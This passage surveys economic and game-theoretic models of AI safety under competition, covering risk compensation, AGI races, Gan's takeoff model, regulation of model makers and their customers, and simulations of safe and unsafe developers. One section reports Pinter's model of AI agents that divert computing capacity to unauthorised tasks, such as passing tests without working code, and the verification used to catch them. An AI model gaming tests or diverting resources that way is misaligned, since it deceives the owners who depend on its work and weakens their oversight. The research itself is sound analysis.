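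Taking extra risk in response to a safety gain is known as risk compensation. Drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster, which usually reduces the seatbelt's benefit but doesn't eliminate it. Companies also want to beat their rivals, and in this model that competition can eliminate the benefit completely. A safety insight can even increase total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and who wins depends on performance in one particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase very unlikely in practice.

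Companies already at the limit of what they can build, by contrast, become safer, because more performance would be prohibitively expensive and they can't trade the safety gain for it. Oddly, this implies that small safety insights do the most good at careless companies, which are already at their limit, while a company that has been holding back for safety has room to speed up. In the four-company example, D might keep the whole benefit of a technique that A and B would partly use to increase performance, provided that D really is at its limit and isn't just badly run. The model leaves out safety research that raises the limit itself, which would bring back some risk compensation.

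In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found a similar pattern among competing states. When states are not deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer encourages their use, and the extra use can shrink or reverse the safety benefit.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, whose two aggregation rules appeared earlier, studied the price of computing power. Each company in their model buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. In

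$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta},$$

The variable $s$ is the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster (odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance), and $p$ is the company's performance. $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the computing power it puts into safety and performance research. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well the two kinds of research scale, and $\theta$ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

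If a company doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of safety change by a factor of $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the doubling improves the odds by 19 percent at $\theta = 0.5$ and worsens them by 29 percent at $\theta = 2$. Jensen and colleagues found that for identical companies, cheaper computing power raises total risk exactly when $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$. They don't estimate $\theta$, so a government can't use the model to determine whether cheap computing power is currently making the industry safer.

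A subsidy for one company can backfire, because the rival may take less care in order to stay competitive. A very large subsidy avoids this by leaving the rival with practically no chance of winning. The subsidised company can then win while being careful, and total risk can fall close to zero. This result assumes that the reward for winning is fixed. If companies also value better AI for its own sake, the subsidised company may keep pushing for performance even when it is far ahead.

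For smaller subsidies, the best recipient depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose one company is better at turning computing power into performance. If any company can cause the disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive company when $\theta$ is low and the more productive one when $\theta$ is high, though at the highest values of $\theta$ that Jensen and colleagues illustrate, subsidising neither is better still. If only the winner can cause the disaster, it is better to subsidise the more productive company whenever $\theta$ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

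Helping the more careful company reliably reduces risk only under narrow conditions. It is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the careful company believes safety is far harder to achieve than its rival does. If their beliefs differ only slightly, it can increase risk. If the careful company is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising its less careful rival is often better. Without the subsidy, the rival would cut many corners to keep up, whereas the careful company won't sacrifice much safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values, mostly with two companies, but did not prove them mathematically.

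### Speed, safety and the number of companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom, an existential catastrophe, but delays its progress to AGI.

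If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, they put a larger share of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and carries a higher risk of doom. Safety investment therefore depends on market structure as well as total wealth. Ten companies with a tenth of the resources each would together invest less in safety than two companies with half each.

The model also has a critical market size above which companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them; below it, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

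Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 100 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −300, and whoever builds AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. If the company stays out and a rival builds AGI, the company gets −0.3 × 300 = −90. Every company would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than have a rival build it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A limit on every company would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

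More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris reports that in markets with few companies, extra resources may improve safety because developers can spend more on safety alongside capabilities. A donation of computing power could therefore lower the risk in an industry of two companies but raise it in an industry of ten. Based on the model, governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, or run a cautious public AI project, which would encourage private companies to be more careful too.

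In this model, rivals' responses can also increase a safety gain. If one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. If the company could quietly speed up again, its rivals would have no reason to slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a bleaker account of the same race. In its model, the shared catastrophe does not affect when each racer decides to move; only the fear of coming second does. If that is right, rivals would not offset a safety gain by racing faster when the risk of catastrophe falls. But they would not slow down when the risk rises, either.

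### Gan's takeoff model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the offsetting response. The paper adds rivals to the single-developer model described earlier, which has a state risk for each month of use and a step risk for each increase in ability. The new model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research and keeps that share throughout the period. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

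**Hazard and safety knowledge.** The monthly danger from a system of capability $F$ is

$$\lambda = \big[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\,\big]\,e^{-S},$$

where $h$ is the state risk, $k$ the step risk, $\dot F$ the speed of progress and $S$ the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to $S$, which multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by $e^{-1.03}$, or 0.36. Slowing down gives this knowledge time to build up, but it also adds months of exposure. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month. If three companies each put 50 percent of their computing power into research, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month.

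**The prize** is commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a company's chance of winning it. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. The parameter $\kappa$, set at 0.075 per month, determines how much a head start matters. The prize makes up a share $\pi$, set at one half, of everything the companies stand to gain at the end of the takeoff.

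**The hurdle.** A company that considers slowing down by a month counts only the hazard from its own system, which is one $N$th of the industry's hazard when there are $N$ companies. It loses the monthly discount rate $r$, because its rewards come later, and it loses some of its chance at the prize. Multiplying both sides of this comparison by $N$ shows that the company accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

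$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

With three companies and $r$ at 0.25 percent, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every company, the hurdle is only 0.25 percent. This is because the calculation includes the whole industry's hazard, and no company falls behind when they all slow down together.

When three companies race, they put 50 percent of their computing power into research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they put 0.06 percent into research, the takeoff takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent.

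### What happens to a safety gain in Gan's model

Suppose each month of safety research starts to yield more knowledge at every company. The companies then face less danger, and a month of delay removes less of that danger, so they race faster.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share after the response | Risk after the response | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
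| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

Between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain disappears. In the four-company example, a technique that halved each company's catastrophe risk would lower industry risk from 9.7 to 4.9 percent. If each company lost 30 percent of its gain, industry risk would fall only to 6.4 percent.

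Spending more on safety gives a similar result. When every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, while research rises from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. Returns diminish, so a safety share five times as large produces knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. Interpolating in the table suggests that risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the companies hadn't sped up, so speeding up loses them roughly a quarter of this gain too. Under the best common rule for companies with a 25 percent safety share, risk would be 4.1 percent. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model it can lower risk only through this kind of safety effort.

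One company's restraint also achieves far less than a common rule.

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company is restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all three | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the top row, the rivals slow down too, which lowers the risk a little further. If they had stayed at 50 percent research, the restrained company would have lowered the risk from 75 to about 61 percent by itself. With their response, it falls to 57 percent. But rivals don't always respond this way. When one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large relative to what each company keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between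 these cases, so rivals don't respond to slight restraint and slow down only when the restraint is large. A voluntary pledge by all three companies to follow the common rule would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

Open source slows the companies to the same pace as the common rule, without anyone forcing them to. Gan uses the term to mean that every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so all of them work from one shared frontier. This ends the contest, because no company can get ahead. It also makes each company count the full hazard its research adds, because that research advances every company's system. Ending the contest alone would leave research at 0.33 percent, compared with 0.06 percent under open source.

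In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some research private, and both give them a reason to race again. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Gan interprets the catastrophe as AI escaping control, so the result doesn't cover what criminals could do with open-weight models. It also doesn't apply to companies that share only their safety findings. Those companies would still race, and the shared findings would presumably have the same effect as more productive safety research, with companies giving up part of the safety gain to move faster.

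### How well Gan's numbers hold up

The 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then chose $\kappa$ so that racing companies would pick that share. The model therefore shows how companies racing this hard would respond to various changes, but it can't show that real companies race this hard.

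The gap between racing and a common rule persists across a wide range of inputs, though its size varies. The common rule lowers risk by 69 points when the starting risk is 75 percent, but by 21 points, to 3.8 percent, when it is 25 percent. At 75 percent, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the gap, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the contest and the shared hazard. At 25 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent, and most of the gap comes from each company ignoring the hazard it imposes on the others. If the starting risk is below about 12 percent or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes companies choose 50 percent research. With $\kappa$ held at 0.075, they put 95 percent into research in a 12-month takeoff and 33 percent in a 36-month one.

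Gan calculated the 26 to 34 percent loss only for the 75 percent scenario, so that estimate is less certain than the gap. The estimate also depends on safety knowledge accumulating quickly. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, companies race at the 95 percent maximum and risk rises to 89 percent. At half the baseline, Gan found no equilibrium in which the companies behave alike.

Two simplifications matter more when applying the result to real companies. The first is that safety effort is fixed, so companies can respond to a safety gain only by changing speed. A real company might also cut its safety budget after a breakthrough, which would increase the loss. The second is that serving customers has no value in the model. Gan had to fix the budget for this reason, because a company free to choose would move all the computing power it uses to serve customers into safety.

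Leaving out customers probably has the opposite effect, overstating the loss. At a 25 percent safety share, the model's companies put the remaining 75 percent into research, leaving nothing to sell. A real company needs revenue to pay for its computing power, so it couldn't speed up that much and would keep more of its safety gain. The net effect of the two simplifications is unknown.

### Where the models disagree

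In most of these models, more competitors mean more risk, but this result depends on their assumptions. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The baseline assumes that adding a company doesn't add any danger in itself. If each system instead brings its own fixed hazard, companies may race less hard as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, with up to five companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can reduce risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

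The models differ more sharply on how companies respond to danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can each change speed at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate $g$, a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no risk as long as the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Beyond it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible. Pacing along the threshold is at least as profitable for both companies as racing forever when

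$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} \ge (1-g)(\alpha - \beta).$$

The left side is the hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate. The right side is the growth both companies give up by pacing, since $\alpha - \beta$ is the rate at which their profits grow when they advance together at full speed.

Suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year at full speed and the threshold rises at half that speed. Pacing then lowers growth by 5 percentage points. If racing carries a constant 6 percent yearly hazard, both companies do better by pacing, which carries no risk. If a safety technique then cuts the hazard of racing by a third, to 4 percent, racing becomes more profitable than pacing, and two companies that had been safe could end up with a 4 percent hazard every year. They would offset more than the whole safety gain by racing, whereas the companies in Gan's model offset about 30 percent of theirs.

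Safety research that raises the threshold faster has the opposite effect. If the threshold rose at 70 percent of full speed, pacing would reduce growth by only 3 points and would again be worthwhile at a 4 percent hazard. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in general, faster safety progress favours pacing, while a lower hazard favours racing. At intermediate hazards both are stable, so two companies facing identical risks could race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other.

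## Market models: suppliers, customers and prices

Companies that build products on another company's AI model buy the model's safety along with its abilities. Suppose B, C and D in the four-company example all run on A's model. If A cuts its failure rate by 10 percent only in its own products, ordinary harm falls from 17 to 16.6 failures per million tasks. If A makes the same improvement to the model it sells to everyone, the other three benefit without having to copy the technique, and harm falls to 15.3.

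But the customers may then spend less on their own safeguards, and A may spend less if it knows its customers will make up the difference. Models of supply chains and prices estimate how much of a safety gain remains after these responses. Unlike the race models, they don't include a prize for finishing first.

### A weak standard that backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product one after the other. A model maker first chooses the technology's initial levels of performance and safety. A specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, then adds to both and sells the result. Safer and more capable products earn more revenue, which the companies split in fixed proportions. Each company pays for its own effort, and doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Before either company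 starts, a regulator can set a minimum safety level for the model maker, the specialist or both.

In the basic example, each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, an effort of $x$ costs $x^2$, and each company keeps half the revenue. Each company therefore stops at an effort of 0.25, where the cost of adding slightly more safety equals the company's half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

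Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 from the specialist alone. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule lets the model maker cut its own safety effort to zero, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway or leave the market. The model maker loses 0.05 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist raises its effort from 0.25 to 0.4, and total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

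In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than it would be without the rule. Below 0.375, the model maker would lose more revenue than it saved. Above 0.5, the rule makes the product safer, though the specialist does all the safety work. Above 0.75, the specialist would quit unless the model maker contributed more.

The effect is common because a floor just below the unregulated level lets the model maker save a lot of effort while losing almost no revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as here, and both companies' costs satisfy

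$$c_{\alpha\beta} < \min\left(\sqrt{c_{\alpha\alpha}c_{\beta\beta}},\; \frac{c_{\alpha\alpha}r_\beta}{r_\alpha},\; \frac{c_{\beta\beta}r_\alpha}{r_\beta}\right).$$

Here $c_{\alpha\alpha}$ and $c_{\beta\beta}$ measure the cost of performance and safety, $r_\alpha$ and $r_\beta$ the revenue from each, and $c_{\alpha\beta}$ how much more expensive one becomes when a company invests in the other. In practice, the condition means that both companies would invest in both safety and performance without any rule. If they invested nothing in safety without a rule, they would have no safety effort to cut. Even when the companies could renegotiate their revenue shares after learning of the rule, some floors still backfired under all three bargaining methods that Laufer and colleagues simulated.

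Standards on both companies can work much better. If the model maker has to reach 0.3 and the finished product 0.6, each company contributes 0.3. The product is a fifth safer, and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.21. Neither would make the extra effort alone, because it would pay the full cost and give half the revenue to the other. A promise to do more wouldn't be enough without a binding rule, since the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking it. Their joint profit is highest when the standards are 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product, which makes the product twice as safe as it would be without regulation.

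Weak standards can reduce total safety even when they cover both companies. With minimums of 0.1 for the model maker and 0.4 for the product, the model maker cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0.1, and total safety again falls to 0.4. A standard on the model maker alone never lowers total safety in this model.

### Competing customers and their supplier

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, adds competition among the customers. One provider sells access to its model to several rival firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider pays nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. It chooses its safety investment first and then negotiates fees. The firms then decide how much to invest in safety themselves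 and how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit sold is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the amount of safety training data that the provider collects and $k$ is the amount that the firm adds. The cost $a$ remains even with perfect training, $b$ sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and $\beta$ is how quickly it reduces them. The exponent $\rho$ is below 1 because the provider's data suits each firm less well than the firm's own. However, the provider's data helps every firm at once.

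Each firm has a target for the total, $k + n^{\rho}$, and adds only what the provider hasn't supplied. Suppose the target is 100. If the provider's contribution rises from 40 to 60, the firms cut theirs from 60 to 40, and their products are no safer. The provider can make the products safer only by contributing more than 100, at which point the firms add nothing.

Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and helps it win customers from rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they switch. With $m$ firms, Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm values lower costs more than the industry does by a factor of

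$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With four firms and $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor is 2. If $\beta$ is 1, the firms' target is then 41 percent above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make each firm invest more, because a new competitor reduces the others' sales and profits, which lowers their targets. If the benchmark also includes what consumers gain from cheaper products, four firms invest too much only when $\gamma$ is above two thirds.

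The provider invests more as the number of firms grows, because the same safety work earns fees from more customers. But it often invests less than would maximise industry profit, since it receives only part of what its work is worth to the firms. If it captures half the gains through a flat subscription and $\rho$ is 0.5, it collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still add data of their own. While they do, they make up the shortfall at greater expense, so the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe.

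In Tsoy's model, a safety floor for the firms never reduces total investment. A floor below the firms' target changes nothing, but a very strict one could make firms stop using the AI model. Tsoy says this result differs from Laufer and colleagues' because they assume quadratic costs and leave out competition and bargaining over fees.

The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that the downstream firms respond differently when the provider cuts its safety effort. In the backfiring example, the unregulated specialist adds 0.25 regardless of how safe the model already is. A provider that cuts its effort therefore gets a less safe product and less revenue, unless a floor forces the specialist to make up the difference. Tsoy's firms make up the difference without being forced to, so a weak floor gives the provider no new reason to cut. Which market model fits better depends on whether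 real customers add a fixed amount of safety or aim for a fixed total. Researchers could test this by tracking what customers spend on their own safeguards after a provider changes its AI model.

In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't change investment either. The provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and everyone's profit stays the same.

These results don't cover catastrophic risks. Tsoy considers only smaller errors, which become predictably less frequent as training data grows and which lose money for the firm responsible. A shared catastrophe would hurt a careful travel agency as much as a careless one, so preventing it wouldn't help an agency win customers from its rivals.

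### Wages, prices and AI agents that divert resources

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, does include a risk that everyone shares. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can use the capacity for productive work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without writing software that does what the firm needs. The firm's owner can't directly control this choice. With capacity $A$, the agent picks the amount of diversion $b$ that maximises

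$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b) + \psi \log\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right).$$

Here $\Pi$ is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work. The second term is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task, where $\psi$ sets its weight and $b_0$ sets how quickly the extra reward shrinks. Total diversion across the economy, $X$, causes a common loss with probability $q = 1 - e^{-\xi X}$, where $\xi$ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys part of everyone's income, and $m(X)$ is the share they can expect to keep.

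Falling wages discourage further diversion. If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI to combine with labour and want fewer workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until firms hire them all. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because the agents also value profit, they have less reason to divert more.

The common risk weakens this restraint because it lowers the profit that firms expect to keep but not the agents' reward from the unauthorised task. If the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, where a common loss destroys 99 percent of output, agents may divert about 3 percent of all capacity or about 87 percent. The chance of a common loss is about 14 percent in the first state and 99 percent in the second.

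Small safety gains can therefore add up unevenly. In this example, a technique that cut the weight $\psi$ by 20 percent at every firm would leave the high-diversion state possible, while a 30 percent cut would rule it out. The numbers are illustrative. Pinter has a small survey of language models but no measurements of real diversion.

### More verification, or less capacity

Owners in the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that expose code that only appears to work. Verification of intensity $s$ multiplies the weight $\psi$ by $e^{-s}$. An owner who buys more verification expects the agent to divert less and the firm to earn more at today's wages. But when all firms verify more, they have more useful AI, compete for the same workers and push wages up. Useful work becomes less profitable than each owner expected, which cancels part of the fall in diversion.

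Without a common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification, and people would be better off if every firm cut back a little. With a common risk, verification also makes a common loss less likely, and the lower risk gives agents everywhere more reason to do useful work. Individual owners ignore both benefits. More verification at unchanged capacity raises welfare only if these benefits outweigh the wage effect. They do in Pinter's numerical example, but his formulas imply that they wouldn't if the risk were less than about a quarter as sensitive to diversion.

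Moving money from capacity to verification avoids this problem. If every firm installs slightly less AI capacity and spends the savings on verification, then with the right balance useful capacity stays the same, because the entire cut comes out of what agents would have diverted. Firms don't need more workers, so wages don't rise and cancel part of the gain.

In the numerical example, firms own 1.196 units of capacity, of which agents divert 0.443. If firms move spending from capacity to verification, they reduce capacity by about 0.0054 units for every 0.01 of extra verification, and diversion falls by about 0.0055. Total spending stays the same, output rises very slightly and a common loss becomes less likely. This raises welfare about twice as much as adding the same amount of verification without reducing capacity.

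Pinter proves that a small shift of this kind raises welfare if owners start from their most profitable mix of capacity and verification, diversion raises the common risk, and the feedback between the two isn't strong enough to keep amplifying itself. The proof doesn't determine how large the shift should be. Unlike most safety techniques, the shift also limits how much AI capacity firms install.

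### Less diversion but more risk

Pinter finds that firms in a single-sector economy install too much AI capacity, at least when risk feedback is weak enough. A second sector can reverse this result. In one example, the economy needs both software and consumer devices. Software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity, while device agents divert 0.25 percent. If device makers install more capacity, they make more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so software agents gain more from useful work and divert less.

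Pinter's results imply that, for each extra unit of device capacity, device agents divert about 0.0026 units more and software agents divert about 0.024 units less, so total diversion falls by about 0.021 units.

But diversion may be more dangerous in one sector than in the other. If a diverted unit in the device sector adds 20 times as much to the common risk as one in software, the extra 0.0026 units of device diversion add as much risk as 0.052 units of software diversion. That is more than the 0.024-unit fall in software diversion, so risk rises even though total diversion falls. Risk rises whenever device diversion is more than about nine times as dangerous as software diversion. The increase is tiny in Pinter's example, and welfare still improves because the economy produces more. But a regulator who tracked only total diversion would wrongly conclude that risk had fallen.

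### Whether markets supply too little safety

| Model | Main things held fixed | Harm included | Too little safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | One model maker, one specialist, and the revenue that safety earns | None beyond lost revenue | Yes, compared with what would maximise joint profit |
| Tsoy | One provider and a set number of identical firms | Accidents that cost the firms money | Often at the provider; generally not at the firms, compared with what would maximise industry profit |
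| Pinter | The number of workers and the kind of reward that tempts agents | A common loss of income | Depends on the risk; always too little relative to AI capacity under the conditions above |

The models' results differ because safety investment affects other people differently in each. Others receive part of the benefit from investment by Tsoy's provider, Pinter's owners and both companies in the backfiring model, and this public-good problem pushes their investment down. A company tends to invest too much when its gain comes at someone else's expense or disappears once everyone does the same. Tsoy's firms take customers from one another, and Pinter's owners don't anticipate that wages will rise when they all invest.

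The conclusions also depend on the benchmarks. Laufer and colleagues compare the outcome with the two companies' joint profit, and Tsoy's main benchmarks leave out injuries to consumers that firms don't pay for. Counting a large harm to outsiders would usually strengthen the case for more safety investment, but Tsoy finds that counting harm to consumers lowers the best level of investment if most of that harm comes from accidents that no amount of training can prevent. Safer models lower firms' costs, so firms sell more, and these accidents increase with sales.

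## Simulations and laboratory games of safety adoption

If a safety technique cuts failures by a fraction $e$ (its efficacy) at every company that adopts it, ordinary harm across the industry falls by the fraction

$$e \times \frac{\sum_{\text{adopters}} s_i\,p_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} s_i\,p_i},$$

where $s_i$ and $p_i$ are again share of use and failure rate. The second factor is coverage, with each adopter weighted by the harm it causes.

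Suppose a technique halves both kinds of risk in the four-company example. Company A adopts it now, B after six months, C after twelve, and D never does.

| Period | Users of the technique | Share of use covered | Ordinary harm per million tasks | Yearly catastrophe risk at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 0% | 17 | 9.7% |
| First six months | A | 40% | 15 | 9.3% |
| Next six months | A and B | 70% | 13.5 | 8.8% |
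| After a year | A, B and C | 90% | 11.5 | 7.9% |

When the technique is 50 percent effective and covers 90 percent of use, ordinary harm falls by 32 percent, less than the 45 percent obtained by multiplying the two figures. The fall is smaller because D, which has not adopted the technique, causes over a third of ordinary harm with a tenth of the use. Catastrophe risk falls by only 19 percent. If D alone adopted the technique, catastrophe risk would fall by 30 percent, to 6.8 percent.

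Because B and C adopt late, harm averages 14.25 failures per million tasks in the first year, and the three companies prevent only half of what they could have prevented by adopting together. Techniques can also stop working, for example when attackers learn to get around a filter. If this one fails everywhere 18 months after A adopts it, harm over those 18 months is 22 percent lower than before adoption, and then returns to 17 failures per million tasks. A company that always adopts a year late gets no benefit from techniques that stop working after a year.

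The adoption dates in this example are invented. Simulations can explore why B would follow A at all, and why D might not.

### Companies that copy what pays

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads when participants copy whoever is doing well, whereas the companies in most race models work out their best response to everyone else. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory to simulate 100 developers that race each other in pairs for supremacy in some area of AI.

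In each round, two developers each work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs $c$ and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and proceeds at a higher speed $s$. The developers split a market benefit $b$ each round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete $W$ steps wins a prize $B$, which they share if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability $p_r$.

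From time to time one developer compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{own}})}},$$

where $f$ stands for earnings and $\beta$ for how strongly earnings influence the choice. At $\beta = 0$ the developer tosses a coin. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

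In a short race the prize dwarfs everything else. Average prize money per round, in units of $B/W$, is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | $(1-p_r)\,s$ | $(1-p_r)\,s/2$ |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if $p_r > 1 - 1/s$. But safe behaviour has to do better than that to take over. It has the advantage only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

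$$\frac{1}{2} + 0 > \frac{3}{2}(1-p_r)\,s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. At a 60 percent risk, for instance, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.3 each. But when an unsafe developer meets a safe one, the unsafe developer earns 0.6 and the safe one earns nothing, so unsafe behaviour spreads until everyone earns 0.3. In races with more teams, the upper threshold is higher because one unsafe team is enough to beat any number of safe ones. As the number of teams grows, the threshold rises until safety no longer spreads unaided at any level of risk.

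When the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, unsafe development is the better collective outcome in the model, which includes developers' earnings but not harm to the public. At a 20 percent risk, unsafe developers earn 0.6 each and safe ones 0.5, but the ranking reverses if the harm to outsiders from each disaster is greater than a third of the prize's value. The catastrophes that most concern AI researchers seem likely to do far more harm than that.

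In long races, income from each round matters more than the distant prize. The model includes a chance that customers find out about unsafe work and the developer loses that round's income, a loss that barely matters in a short race. In a very long race, with $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$, the payoffs imply that a 50 percent chance of exposure each round gives safe behaviour the advantage even if unsafe work never causes a disaster. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival's last move also help to keep long races safe, but not short ones, because the unsafe rival already has the lead by the time they respond.

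### Sanctions and pledges

Safe developers could try to remove their rivals' speed advantage. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them, but lose some speed themselves. In the extreme case, both stop and neither wins the prize. Each type's success then depends on how well it does against its own kind. Safe pairs earn more than unsafe pairs above the lower threshold, so this sanction lets safety spread throughout the dilemma zone.

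Sanctions also suppress risk-taking below that threshold, where it benefits the developers. Han and colleagues find that rewards avoid this problem. In several scenarios, safe developers that help each other by sharing knowledge or staff can become faster while remaining safe.

Voluntary pledges are another way to avoid punishing everyone who takes risks. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can promise each other to work safely. The promise binds only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it is sanctioned. A developer that refuses to pledge can take risks without sanction, but a rival that wanted a pledge will then take risks too, so refusing no longer gives an unsafe developer a slower rival to exploit.

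When pledges are available, developers that openly take risks dominate at low risk, and developers that pledge and punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risk, developers that are safe without any pledge take over. Pledges work best when punishers lose little speed. If a developer gives up 0.3 units of speed to slow a cheat by 1 unit, few cheats survive. If it gives up a full unit, some developers make the pledge and break it. Sanctions by an outside institution give similar results.

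These pairwise deals are harder to apply to a whole industry. Suppose A, B and C want a pledge and D refuses. In the simulation, A could work safely in its race with B and unsafely in its race with D. A real company that builds one main model has to choose a single level of care for both races, so D's refusal could undo the pledge among the other three. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results in larger races but leave pledges among several developers to future work.

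### Who competes with whom

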